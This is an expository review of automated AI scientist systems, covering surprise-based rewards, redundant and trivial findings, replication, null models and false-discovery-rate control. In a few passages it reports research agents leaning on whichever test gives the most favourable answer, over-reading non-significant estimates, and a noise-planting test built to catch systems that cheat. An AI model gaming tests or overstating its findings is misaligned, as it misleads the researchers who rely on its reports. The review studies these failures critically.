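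When Rewolinski and colleagues built artificial outcomes with a known amount of signal, the agent's answers generally became more positive as the signal grew. The larger problem was that single runs were unreliable. They conclude that a "yes" was not well supported in six of the 11 datasets, although a single run might have reported one. The agent's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were.

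They also saw agents read too much into estimates that were not significant and rely on whichever test gave the most favourable answer. An agent that does this would record fewer false disappointments and more false discoveries than one that treats every null result as a refutation, so the direction of the error may vary between systems.

Codex received no reward for surprise in these runs. Luo and colleagues also planted noise when they tested two AI scientist systems, randomly changing 20% or 30% of the labels in a classification task. They did this to catch cheating, since a system that doesn't cheat should not score much above 80% or 70%, respectively, and the test did not involve surprise. No published experiment appears to give pure noise to a research agent rewarded for surprise.

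A simple experiment would be to shuffle a dataset, keep the real column names and give it to AutoDiscovery with the usual budget. Every relationship it reported would be false, so if it kept producing surprisals, that would be strong evidence for the noisy-TV argument. Shuffled data might even produce more surprisals than real data, because the column names would lead the model to predict relationships that the shuffling had removed.

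### Surprise and replication in human science

Human researchers have long worked under something like a reward for surprise, because journals and readers favour unexpected results. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications, whose effects were on average about half as large.

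The more surprising an original effect was, the less likely it was to replicate. The correlation was about −0.24, so surprise accounted for only around 6% of the variation in replication success. The base-rate calculation predicts the direction of the correlation but not that it would be so weak. It may be weak partly because raters can judge only roughly how improbable a hypothesis was. Differences between fields may explain part of the correlation, because about half of the effects in cognitive psychology replicated but only a quarter of those in social psychology.

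Gilbert, King, Pettigrew and Wilson disputed the collaboration's pessimistic conclusion in a 2016 comment, arguing that many replications differed too much from the originals. In one original study, Israelis imagined the consequences of military service, while in the replication Americans imagined the consequences of a honeymoon. The collaboration replied that the comment's optimistic reading relied on statistical misunderstandings and selective use of the data. The criticism weakens the 36% figure more than the link with surprise. Poorly matched replications would lower the success rate of ordinary and surprising effects alike, unless surprising effects depend more on the exact setting, which is possible.

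Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared citation counts for papers that large replication projects had tested in psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated. Only 12% of the citations that came after a failed replication acknowledged it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to results they find interesting.

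Later evidence weakens their finding that citations hardly responded to failed replications. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that citations fell by 14% on average afterwards. Scientists do respond to failed replications, but slowly and only in part. The 153-citation gap is also uncertain, because a few highly cited papers can greatly raise an average. Neither study measured how surprising the papers were.

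The citation gap still weakens the case for using surprise as a reward. AutoDiscovery's designers relied on a study by Shi and Evans that used citations to measure the success of surprising papers. If unreliable papers also get cited, some of the papers counted as successes may have been interesting to many people but wrong.

### Kosmos and its audit

Kosmos, an AI scientist system from Edison Scientific, gives some idea of how often such systems are wrong without a reward for surprise. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective, and Kosmos runs cycles of data analysis and literature search for up to 12 hours before writing its reports. There is no evidence that surprise guides its search, so its error rate is only a possible baseline for systems that select for surprise.

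In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The experts judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. The rate was 85.5% (47 of 55) for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% (23 of 28) for statements from the literature, but only 57.9% (11 of 19) for synthesis statements, in which Kosmos interprets its findings. With so few synthesis statements, the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

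A data analysis statement counted as accurate if an expert could reproduce it. This shows that Kosmos analysed the data correctly, but not that the result would appear in new data. The overall error rate also averages dull and surprising statements together. If each of the 21 inaccurate statements were three times as likely to surprise a reader as each of the 81 accurate ones, about 44% of the surprising statements would be wrong.

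One of Kosmos's showcase results includes a doubtful inference from a null result. Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of 17 mice, some of which had been cooled, and reproduced the main finding of a study it had not seen. It then looked for correlations that would point to a rival explanation, found no strong ones and ruled the explanation out. Even with all 17 mice, such a test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only a little more than half the time. Mitchener and colleagues agree that the conclusion is not definitive, but their reason is that the data showed how much of each chemical was present, not how fast the mice were making it.

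*When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025), an independent audit in radiation biology, tested three of the system's hypotheses by comparing the genes it had chosen with thousands of random choices from the same data.

- They judged one hypothesis well supported in part. Kosmos had named two genes whose activity was supposed to predict how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. For CDO1 the correlation was 0.70 across 16 cell lines, and only 0.39% of random genes did as well. For the other gene, OGT, the correlation was 0.23, which 34.1% of random genes matched or exceeded.
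- They judged another uncertain. A set of 12 genes was supposed to predict the return of prostate cancer after treatment. In 248 patients it ranked risk better than all but 1.7% of random sets, but 37% of random sets had an effect at least as large.
- They judged the third false. Kosmos had claimed that the activity of DNA repair genes before radiation predicts how strongly cells activate the p53 pathway, which responds to DNA damage. The correlation was −0.40 across four cell lines, and 75.6% of random gene sets had a correlation at least as strong.

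One clear success in three is too little to estimate a success rate, since it is statistically compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 91%. The verdicts are also less firm than they sound. With four cell lines, even a perfect rank correlation has a p-value of 0.083, so the standard test could never have reached significance. The audit shows that the data did not support the claim about DNA repair genes, but four cell lines are far too few to show that the claim is false.

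Conversely, the success of CDO1 may be due to chance. The auditors used the same datasets as Kosmos, which they acknowledge as a limitation. In their comparison, 39 of 10,000 random genes correlated at least as strongly as CDO1, so anyone who searched the whole table would find dozens of such genes even if none had any influence. If Kosmos picked CDO1 because it stood out in these 16 cell lines, the audit could only confirm that it stands out there. Measurements from other cell lines would show whether the relationship is real.

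## True but redundant or trivial results

Replication cannot filter out every worthless result, because some are true. A redundant result follows from what the system has already found. For example, if a system studying hospital records has found that patients admitted at weekends stay longer, the finding that patients admitted on weekdays leave sooner is redundant. A trivial result is new but doesn't help answer any question that anyone has, such as the finding that patients admitted in January are more likely to arrive wearing gloves. Both findings would hold up in other hospitals.

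Redundant and trivial results need different remedies. A system can in principle recognise a redundant result from its own records, but it cannot recognise a trivial one that way because those records do not show what people want to know.

### Paying repeatedly for one discovery

AutoDiscovery, which uses Bayesian surprise as a reward for hypothesis search, is prone to redundancy because it scores every hypothesis against a prior that never changes. Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, so that learning the answer provides 1 bit of information, and the system tests ten different wordings of the question. If it updated its prior after each test, it would gain 1 bit from the first test and nothing from the other nine. The information an ideal Bayesian can expect to gain about a question never exceeds its initial uncertainty, however many tests it runs. With a fixed prior, the system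 instead counts 1 bit for every test and records 10 bits of surprise in total, even though it has learned only 1 bit.

Hypotheses can be redundant without being exact restatements. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that people from large families save more, and 0.9 after it reads the analysis. Its probability may rise by the same amount when the claim is tested separately for women, men and people over 40. Someone who remembered the first result might start at 0.8 for women, and would hardly be surprised to end up at 0.9.

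In June 2026 Agarwal and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave experts 50 of AutoDiscovery's hypotheses in neuroscience and 50 in social science, each with the five most similar hypotheses the system had already tested and the outcomes of those tests. The experts changed their beliefs in about half the cases. Among the hypotheses AutoDiscovery had counted as surprising, the experts judged the earlier results informative for 13 of 44 (29.5%) in neuroscience and 8 of 32 (25%) in social science.

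The samples are small, so the true rates could plausibly lie anywhere from about 13% to 44%. Agarwal and colleagues describe these hypotheses as substantially implied by earlier discoveries, which is stronger than saying that the earlier results were informative. But the experts saw only five earlier results each time, so they could have missed some redundancy. The paper's appendix on the expert study is still a placeholder, so the number of experts and their exact instructions are unknown.

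The team then gave the model earlier findings before asking for its prior. They used three runs of 200 hypotheses from each of five datasets, on subjects such as mortgages, fertility and the evolution of freshwater fish. GPT-5-mini supplied the beliefs, and a shift of at least 0.3 in the average answer counted as a surprisal. The table shows the average number of surprisals per run.

| What the model saw before stating its prior | Surprisals in 200 tests |
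|---|---|
| The hypothesis alone | 85.1 |
| Findings selected by Mem0, a memory system for language models | 61.6 |
| All earlier findings | 56.9 |
| The 25 most similar earlier findings | 53.3 |

Showing the model the 25 most similar findings removed about 37% of the surprisals. Showing it all the findings worked slightly less well and, in longer runs of 800 tests, used more than eight times as much text.

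The 37% is a net figure, because the updated prior removed 53.5% of the original surprisals, or about 46 per run, but created about 14 new ones. Roughly a quarter of the surprisals under the updated prior were therefore results that had not been surprising under the fixed prior.

Some of the new surprisals may be valuable. If a bank has turned down more young applicants than old ones in nine regions, the model will predict the same in a tenth, and the opposite result is a real surprise that could go undetected with a fixed prior. Others may be mistakes, where the model applies an earlier finding to an unrelated case. Chance variation in the model's answers probably accounts for some changes in both directions. The study counts every new surprisal against the method, so its measure would favour a model that produced no surprisals.

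### Changing the reward was not enough

The obvious fix is to base the search's reward on the updated prior. When Agarwal and colleagues changed only the reward, however, the number of results that were surprising under that prior barely changed, probably because the reward affects only which branch the search chooses. Even that choice may not have changed much. If a similar share of the surprisals in every branch is redundant, the correction lowers every branch's success rate by a similar proportion, and the same branch still ranks highest.

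The team got a better result by replacing the random choice of a hypothesis within a branch. They added three steps before the system runs a test.

- A filter compares the model's belief in a candidate with and without the earlier findings. If the two differ by more than 0.2, the earlier findings already say a good deal about the candidate, and the system discards it.
- A diversity rule converts each hypothesis into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the candidate least similar to its 25 nearest neighbours among those already tested.
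- A duplicate check discards candidates that mean the same as a tested hypothesis or as another candidate.

Each step catches something that the others miss. If a hypothesis is unlike anything tested before, so is its negation, and the diversity rule would select both. The filter rejects the negation because the first result has already settled it. If a hypothesis had an unsurprising result, however, the filter lets a copy of it through, since that result barely changed the model's belief, and the duplicate check then catches the copy.

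In runs of 500 tests, the three steps and the new reward together produced 30.6% more surprisals than the original search, or about 41 more per run, measured against the updated prior. Much of this gain came from the duplicate check. Adding the check to the original search reduced the advantage to 13.4%, or about 21 surprisals. Restoring the old reward while keeping the three steps made little difference.

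For AutoDiscovery, a better reward could not make up for a poor choice of candidates. The system receives the reward only after running a test, and the reward influences later choices only through a branch's average. The filter checks each hypothesis before the test and requires only a few more queries to the model. This may not hold for other kinds of systems. In the curious agents of the 2018 maze, the reward trained the network that chose every action, so changing the reward could change everything the agent did.

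The 30.6% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because the filter uses the same updated prior that defines success. The count does not measure whether the additional findings were true or worth having.

In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) offer evidence that does not depend on surprise. Their agents design experiments to recover a hidden law, such as the rate law of an enzyme reaction, and are scored on whether they find it. On the enzyme task, a standard agent's most common failure was exploring only a narrow set of hypotheses or neglecting relevant directions. Their own system keeps a record of hypotheses, evidence and unexplained observations. It drafts four candidates at a time and selects one for its fit to the evidence and the novelty of its direction.

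On the enzyme task, the system's accuracy was up to 21.0% higher, in relative terms, than the strongest rival's. One of the rivals also chose among four candidates, so choosing among candidates does not explain the gain by itself. The record of past evidence and a final check before the agent submits its answer probably contributed. Still, the result supports the view that an agent needs help choosing what to test. Yu and colleagues also point out that a change of belief is not necessarily progress.

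Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may suppress hypotheses that deserve another look when stronger or conflicting evidence appears. For example, the filter would tend to discard the hypothesis about the bank's tenth region before the system could find the exception. The filter would also need to exempt deliberate replications, because a hypothesis that has already been tested is the most redundant kind.

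### An endless supply of small truths

Rewarding learning progress, the fall in prediction error from new observations, does not solve the problem of trivial results. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) aims to recruit around 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle. Its 2021–2023 edition has over 700 variables, according to *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025), and 700 variables form 244,650 pairs.

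Many of these pairs are probably slightly correlated for no interesting reason. In *Crud (Re)Defined*, Orben and Lakens (2020) discuss the old idea that everything correlates with everything else in behavioural research, and argue that large datasets have made it more relevant. In a sample of 10,000 people, a correlation of 0.03 has a p-value of about 0.003, yet it accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in either variable.

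A learner can make real progress on every such pair. Suppose it expects the correlations to be scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 10,000 people it can measure each one to within about 0.01, so its typical error falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and the improvement holds up in new data from the same population. The information gain from one pair is

½ · log₂(1 + (0.05 / 0.01)²) ≈ 2.35 bits

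By comparison, learning whether a drug works yields at most 1 bit. The reward for a pair fades once the learner has measured it, as it should, but the next unrelated pair gives just as large a reward. Five hundred tests would cover 0.2% of the pairs, and after testing all the pairs, the learner could move on to subgroups, combinations of three variables and the next edition of the survey.

AutoDiscovery's reward has the same weakness. If the model cannot predict whether two items are positively or negatively correlated, its belief in a positive correlation starts near 0.5. A clear result might move it to 0.9 or 0.1, and either shift exceeds 0.3. Updating the prior would not help, because the result for one arbitrary pair reveals little about the next. The diversity rule is meant to reduce redundancy, but it might push the search towards more trivial results by favouring pairs unlike any the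 system has tried.

Designers of learning agents have run into the same difficulty. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly new ways. In one experiment, the researchers trained agents in a simplified version of Minecraft with 15 useful tasks, 90 dull variations on them, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely hard tasks. Agents that practised whatever they were improving at did worse than agents that also used a language model to screen out boring tasks. However, the researchers decided which tasks were boring, and there is no such list for scientific research.

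Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, come closer to a formal distinction. They treat learning as finding shorter descriptions of data. A new observation may be random relative to what the system knows, or it may contain a regularity that shortens only its own description. In the most interesting case, it allows shorter descriptions of data the system already had. An isolated correlation between two survey items shortens only its own description, whereas a good theory shortens the descriptions of many other observations.

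This is useful, but a reward for total bits saved still adds the two kinds of saving together, so enough isolated correlations will outweigh a theory. A discovery with a wide effect can also be unimportant. Finding that one clerk recorded every height in the wrong units would simplify thousands of records, but it would interest few people outside that office.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber also prove that, in their setting, the chance of further progress on a piece of data falls exponentially with the time since the last advance. A system that used this to decide when to move on might never leave the survey, because it would always have made a small advance recently.

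### Irrelevant findings in practice

People have already produced something like this endless supply with NHANES data. Suchak and colleagues found 341 papers that used the data to link a single factor to a health condition. These papers averaged 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, then rose to 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. The researchers note that an author could produce more by swapping the supposed cause and effect.

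Some of the findings may also be false. Suchak and colleagues looked at 28 papers that each reported a different study of depression, and only 13 of the 28 associations stayed significant after they corrected for the number of hypotheses. They suspect that AI tools and paper mills, which produce manuscripts for paying clients, caused part of the increase, but their counts cannot prove it. The case shows that a single survey can supply publishable associations faster than anyone needs them, even without a reward for surprise.

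Kosmos has a similar problem, even though a scientist sets its objective. In Edison Scientific's announcement, Sam Rodriques and Michaela Hinks (2025) say that it often chases "statistically significant yet scientifically irrelevant findings". In the technical report, Mitchener and colleagues suggest that the accuracy of its synthesis statements is low because it tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific value. Kosmos also tends to invent unusual measures that are often statistically sound but hard to interpret.

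The developers found that longer runs were more likely to go astray, and they expect a run's value to start falling beyond some length. This seems to conflict with the technical report, in which academic users estimated that the number of valuable findings kept growing up to 20 cycles, the longest run tested. Both can be true if the number of valuable findings grows with run length but the number of irrelevant ones grows faster.

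### What trivial results cost

One might reply that trivial results take little effort to produce and that some will turn out to be useful. Nobody can reliably predict which observations will matter in twenty years, and a system that records thousands of small correlations may save a later researcher some work. In a related argument about NHANES, *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026) treats frequent reuse of a dataset as a sign of its quality and warns against shutting out exploratory, early-stage work.

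The computing is cheap. At launch, Kosmos cost $200 a run, which Rodriques and Hinks called a heavily discounted price. A typical report contains three or four discovery stories with 25 claims each, so each claim cost between $2 and $2.70. The developers often run Kosmos several times on one objective to sample different lines of research, but the total is still small by laboratory standards.

Checking the claims costs more than the run that produced them. Each story rests on eight or nine pieces of work by Kosmos's agents, so a report with three or four stories rests on 24 to 36. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that an expert needs two hours to do one data analysis. If checking each piece took only half an hour, checking the whole report would take 12 to 18 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $1,200 to $1,800, or six to nine times the price of the run. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge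 that no automated method can reliably judge whether a claim is accurate, new and significant.

Trivial results also take up readers' time. Suppose a system produces 500 true results, 25 of which matter, and a scientist has time to read 40 chosen at random. On average, two of those 40 will matter. If the system adds another 500 true but trivial results, the average falls to one, even if producing them took no extra computation.

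The objection is therefore strongest when the results go into a searchable archive that nobody has to read. A researcher who later needs the correlation between two survey items can look it up, and it is almost no burden until then. But a system limited to 500 tests still has one fewer for better questions each time it tests an arbitrary pair.

Trivial results burden other people when they go to journals instead. Byrne and Stender (2025) write in *More science friction for less science fiction* that similar manuscripts have reportedly overwhelmed some journals. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* that publishers are responding by discouraging submissions that use open health datasets. PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider studies based on NHANES alone, and Ide and Nakayama quote the editor of *PLoS One* saying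 that the rejection rate for such papers has risen from 40% to 94%. They consider 94% high and worry about the effect on exploratory research. Their concern is reasonable, but it also weakens the claim that trivial results are harmless, because publishers imposed the restrictions in response to the mass of formulaic papers.

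## Replication and predictive checks

Replication, or testing a finding again on new data, is the usual safeguard against chance results. Most flukes disappear when someone repeats the test because they have no lasting cause. Errors that do have a lasting cause can reappear, and replication then makes them look more credible than they are.

### What a second test adds

In the earlier example with ten true hypotheses among 1,000 and a power of 0.8, a positive result had only a 14% chance of being true. Suppose the system repeats the tests that gave its 8 true positives and roughly 50 flukes, this time on new data. On average 6.4 of the true findings come out positive again, but only 2.5 of the flukes do. A finding that passes both tests has a 72% chance of being true:

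0.01 · 0.8² / (0.01 · 0.8² + 0.99 · 0.05²) = 0.72

A third positive result would raise the chance that the effect is real to 98%. Requiring the second effect to point the same way as the first also helps, because half of all repeated flukes point the other way. With this rule, the chance after two positive results is 84%.

Replication requires a second study for every positive result and loses 1.6 of the 8 true findings. It loses more if the first study exaggerated the effect. A replication designed to have a power of 0.8 for the original estimate has a power of only 0.29 if the true effect is half that size. Effects in the Open Science Collaboration's replications were, on average, about half the size of the originals. Such replications would confirm about as many flukes as true findings in this example. Restoring the power to 0.8 takes four times as many participants.

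### Replicating only the surprises

A system can save money by replicating only its surprising results. The table compares three policies for the earlier mix of 500 plausible hypotheses, half of them true, and 500 long shots, five of them true. Each policy drops any finding that fails its replication.

| What the system replicates | Extra tests | True findings kept | False findings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
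| Nothing | 0 | 204 | 37 |
| Positive results for long shots | 29 | 203 | 14 |
| Every positive result | 241 | 163 | 2 |

Replicating only the findings that seemed unlikely beforehand removes most of the false ones and takes about an eighth of the resources needed to replicate everything. Full replication also discards about 40 true findings that the selective policy keeps. A plausible hypothesis that passes one test and fails the next still has a 77% chance of being true, so dropping it is usually a mistake.

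Selective replication relies on the system's estimate of what is plausible. If the model wrongly predicts an effect, a fluke that matches the prediction will not be surprising, so it will not be retested. The same is true of a programming error that produces the expected answer.

The policy also works badly for surprising null results, which matters for AutoDiscovery because most of its surprisals lowered the model's belief. In the earlier example, where 90% of the hypotheses were true and the tests had a power of 0.3, 87% of the null results were misses. If the system repeats these tests with the same power, 83% of the results that are null both times are still misses. Even a second test with a power of 0.95 would leave 26% as misses. A surprising null result therefore needs a much larger second study, because one of the same size would usually miss a real effect again.

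A system could also replicate a surprising result before rewarding it, so that a fluke doesn't lead to more tests on its branch. With a fixed prior, AutoDiscovery found 85 surprisals in 200 tests. At that rate, a system with a budget of 200 tests could try about 140 hypotheses and replicate the 60 surprising results. It would explore 30% fewer hypotheses but base its search on better evidence.

### Errors that repeat

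The 72% figure holds only if every false finding is a fluke. Suppose ten of the 990 false hypotheses involve a confound, an outside factor that creates an association where there is no effect. For example, doctors might give a useless drug mainly to younger patients, who recover faster anyway. New data from the same hospitals will show the same association, so a confounded hypothesis passes each test as often as a true one. After two tests the system has 6.4 true findings, 6.4 confounded ones and 2.5 flukes, so only 42% of its findings are true. More replications remove the remaining flukes but cannot raise the share of true findings above 50%.

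Bugs also survive new data if the system reuses its code. Different kinds of repetition therefore catch different errors:

| What the system repeats | Chance result | Bug | Confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program on the same data | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| A new program on the same data | Survives | Usually fails | Survives |
| The same program on new data from the same source | Usually fails | Survives | Survives |
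| A new program on data from a randomised experiment | Usually fails | Usually fails | Usually fails |

"Usually" is optimistic for bugs when the same language model writes both programs, since it may misread the same column twice.

A system can split one dataset in half, search for patterns in the first half and test them in the second. This protects against flukes selected by the search, provided the system never looks at the second half while searching. It doesn't replace replication on new data, because both halves come from the same source, such as the same hospitals, and share the same confounds, measurement faults and coding errors.

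Splitting a study in half also reduces its power, for example from 0.8 to about 0.51. At that power, only 26% of true effects would reach significance in both halves, compared with 64% in two full studies. In the one-in-a-hundred example, a finding that passes in both halves has a 51% chance of being true. The second half also becomes a less reliable check with repeated use, because once the system has seen which findings failed there, it can adjust its next hypotheses to fit that half as well.

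### Random genes and shuffled columns

A null model shows how strong a result could look by chance. Nusrat and Nusrat used this method in their audit of Kosmos. To test Kosmos's claim about five DNA repair genes, they averaged the genes' activity in each cell line and correlated the average with the cells' response to radiation. They then repeated the calculation for 10,000 random sets of five genes from the same data. The share of random sets with a correlation at least as strong serves as a p-value.

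Comparing a finding with random alternatives needs no new data and takes little computing. It filters out findings that many arbitrary alternatives could match, which an ordinary significance test may let through. Kosmos's 12-gene score for prostate cancer had a p-value of 0.007 in a standard survival analysis, so a result this strong would be unlikely if the score were unrelated to recurrence. Yet over a third of random 12-gene scores had an effect at least as large. These results can both be right. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that the score may reflect how fast tumour cells divide, which many genes track, so a random set will often predict recurrence too.

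The random baseline treats genes as interchangeable, which Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge is an oversimplification because genes in the same pathway do not vary independently. Averaging 12 genes cancels much of their individual variation if they are unrelated, but not if they rise and fall together. A fairer comparison would use random sets whose genes are as closely correlated as those in the proposed set.

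Shuffling the recovery times in a table of patients assumes that any patient could have had any recovery time if there were no effect. This assumption fails when the rows have an order or belong to groups. For example, two unrelated quantities that both rise over 20 years will correlate strongly, and almost no shuffled version will show as strong a correlation. Shuffling within groups, such as patients of the same hospital, removes some of these false alarms. Confounds that vary within the groups still cause them, because shuffling breaks the link between confound and outcome in the baseline but the link remains in the real data.

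The baseline must also account for how many hypotheses the system tested. In 500 independent tests of useless drugs, there is a 39% chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.001. A system that reports its best result should compare it with the best result from an equally long search of shuffled data. This is quick for simple correlations but slow for an AI scientist. At AutoDiscovery's speed, running 100 searches of 500 hypotheses one after another would take 43 days.

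### Falsification with a running total

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that combines several tests of one hypothesis. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute ideas. POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, that there is no effect, and if it succeeds, it accepts that the effect exists.

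A language model first proposes a measurable consequence of the null hypothesis. It sees the names and descriptions of the available tables but none of the data. A second model call judges whether the consequence really follows, and discards the test if it does not. An agent then writes and runs the analysis, which must produce a p-value. POPPER converts this into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true:

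e = κ · p^(κ − 1), which for κ = 0.5 is 0.5 / √p

The system multiplies the e-values from successive tests and accepts the hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the maximum false positive rate allowed. This is like starting with $1 and betting the full amount on each round of a fair game. A player has at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching $10, so with α = 0.1 the system can check the product after every test and stop at any point without exceeding a 10% false positive rate. Checking ordinary p-values this way would produce too many false positives.

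The flexibility makes each result count for less. A single test reaches a value of 10 only if its p-value is 0.0025 or lower. Two tests with p-values of 0.05 each give a combined value of 5, and three give 11.

In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. A search for physical interactions between proteins gave a p-value of 1, which halved the total to 0.5. The second experiment found that ZAP70 activity correlated with that of interleukin-2 pathway genes across tissues (p = 0.0088), which raised the total to 2.67. The third produced no p-value and, judging by the final total, halved it again. The fourth linked rare variants of ZAP70 to immune traits (p = 0.00047), which raised the total to 30.78, and POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

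The guarantee requires that every consequence POPPER tests follow from the main null hypothesis, that each e-value be valid given the data already used, and that the decision to stop depend only on those data.

The ZAP70 example shows how difficult the first condition is to meet. Two genes can correlate across tissues because immune cells use both, even if neither regulates the other. The correlation test could therefore reject its own null hypothesis even if the main null hypothesis were true. Without that test, the total would have been about 5.8 and POPPER would not have accepted the hypothesis. The formal guarantee does not cover the conclusion, though it may well be correct.

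The second condition is doubtful for famous public datasets. Huang and colleagues require the agents' training to be independent of the data, but a language model may have been trained on papers that report what those data contain. It could then use those results to choose tests that will succeed.

Huang and colleagues measured false positives on data with shuffled columns, and power on hypotheses with published or experimental support. They set α to 0.1 and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, except where the table shows a different setting. One of their two tasks, DiscoveryBench, covers six fields, and the other concerns genes that may regulate interleukin-2.

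| Method | False positives, DiscoveryBench | False positives, interleukin-2 | Power, DiscoveryBench | Power, interleukin-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 64% | 58% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 61% | 90% |
| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 74% | 80% |
| Plain coding agent (ReAct) | 7.8% | 0% | 38% | 1% |
| POPPER with Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23.0% | 78.0% | 84% | 84% |

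With a capable model, POPPER kept false positives close to the limit and found far more true effects than a plain coding agent. The results for the smaller Haiku model show that POPPER's statistics cannot compensate for bad tests. The relevance check was somewhat lenient. It rated 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly implied, while human raters passed 77%. The most common cause of failure was a misinterpreted p-value, which accounted for 35.9% of the failures analyzed.

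Shuffling destroys confounds along with real effects, so these rates do not measure how often POPPER would accept a confounded finding. In a small comparison on the interleukin-2 task, nine computational biologists did about as well as POPPER but took almost ten times as long.

Even with a limit on the false positive rate, most accepted hypotheses can be false when true ones are rare. If 10 of 1,000 hypotheses were true, then with a power of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 10%, POPPER would accept 6 true hypotheses and 99 false ones.

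### Limiting the share of false findings

The false discovery rate is the average share of reported findings that are false. Controlling it addresses the problem of rare truths directly. With e-values, a system can use a procedure called eBH, which ranks K tested hypotheses from the largest e-value to the smallest. It reports the top k, for the largest k that satisfies

(k-th largest e-value) ≥ K / (α · k)

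With 100 hypotheses and α = 0.1, reporting a single finding requires an e-value of at least 1,000, while ten findings can be reported if each has an e-value of at least 100. The procedure works even when the hypotheses overlap, such as when they concern subgroups of the same patients, provided each e-value is valid.

The difficulty for an open-ended search is that eBH needs K in advance. A system that plans for 200 hypotheses and tests 50 has set its threshold four times too high. It can't simply use the final count, because the count may depend on the results. DISCO, a method from Google DeepMind, makes the final count usable by restricting what the search can see. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, prove its guarantee under four assumptions:

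- The system stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value passes a preset limit or it has had a preset number of rounds.
- When choosing what to test next, the system sees only which broad range each e-value falls in, and none of the underlying results.
- The distribution of p-values for a false hypothesis is known.
- Each new observation is independent of earlier ones, given the query that produced it.

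The general bound is

false discovery rate ≤ α · A + K · P

Here K is the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows, and P is the chance that a false hypothesis's e-value passes the preset limit. A is the average final e-value of a false hypothesis that never passes it. For a target of 5%, typical settings give bounds between 4.6% and 11%, so a system may need a stricter α to meet its target. A second version of the guarantee uses the details of the finished run and is often tighter, but it holds only with high probability, about 97% on average in the main experiments.

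Madras and colleagues tested DISCO on the behaviour of generative models. In one task, an agent looked for dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. In another, it looked for prompts that produce too many cats of one colour. The team then tried to replicate every reported pattern with 100 new queries. The table gives averages for the methods under equal query budgets, with α = 0.1.

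| Method | Text tasks: reported, confirmed | Text tasks: false share | Image tasks: reported, confirmed | Image tasks: false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a research log | 7.5, 4.0 | 27% | 8.1, 3.5 | 53% |
| The same agent with eBH | 3.2, 3.0 | 2% | 2.7, 2.4 | 10% |
| Adaptive testing with K fixed in advance | 4.7, 4.4 | 1% | 4.3, 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.4, 7.1 | 0% | 7.1, 6.9 | 1% |
| A separate limit for each hypothesis | 8.4, 7.9 | 1% | 6.1, 5.9 | 1% |

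The share of false patterns is estimated separately because the confirmation test can miss small real effects. Adding eBH to the agents without statistical controls cut their true discoveries by an average of 36%. DISCO avoided much of this loss while reporting almost no false patterns. But on the hardest image task, which concerned symmetry, DISCO confirmed only about one pattern per run, while the agent with a research log confirmed about two.

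The simplest method in the table applies POPPER's kind of limit to each hypothesis separately. It did almost as well as DISCO, but it guarantees nothing about the share of its findings that are false. It failed in a simulation where true patterns were scarce, which is when a search for hypotheses that are unlikely to be true most needs protection against false findings.

DISCO's assumptions suit a model that can answer a new query at any time, but they fit a fixed scientific dataset poorly because every test draws on the same rows. Madras and colleagues leave reusing data and revising hypotheses during the search as open problems. They also caution that a pattern may hold only for the prompts that one setup generates.

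### Keeping a record of belief

StatefulDiscovery, Chen and colleagues' system, is less formal and relies on a lasting record of claims and evidence. It records the expected effect before an analysis, then labels each hypothesis as supported, weakened, refuted or inconclusive, so a null result need not count as a refutation. In one example, a link between faster reading and lower accuracy in dyslexic readers was statistically significant but did not clearly survive a robustness check, so the system kept the claim tentative.

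In this design, a surprising result, one that departs from the recorded expectation, can become a new topic to investigate or a concern to resolve first, but it is not rewarded as a success.

The labels filter out claims that go beyond the analysis. When Chen and colleagues added this step to a version that already listed rival hypotheses, the average support score rose from 3.18 to 3.63 out of 5. But the number of claims fell from 277 to 142, and the number of high-quality claims fell from 62 to 38. Adding a component that decides which topics to pursue raised the high-quality count to 64. A well-analysed fluke can still pass every stage because they all use the same data.

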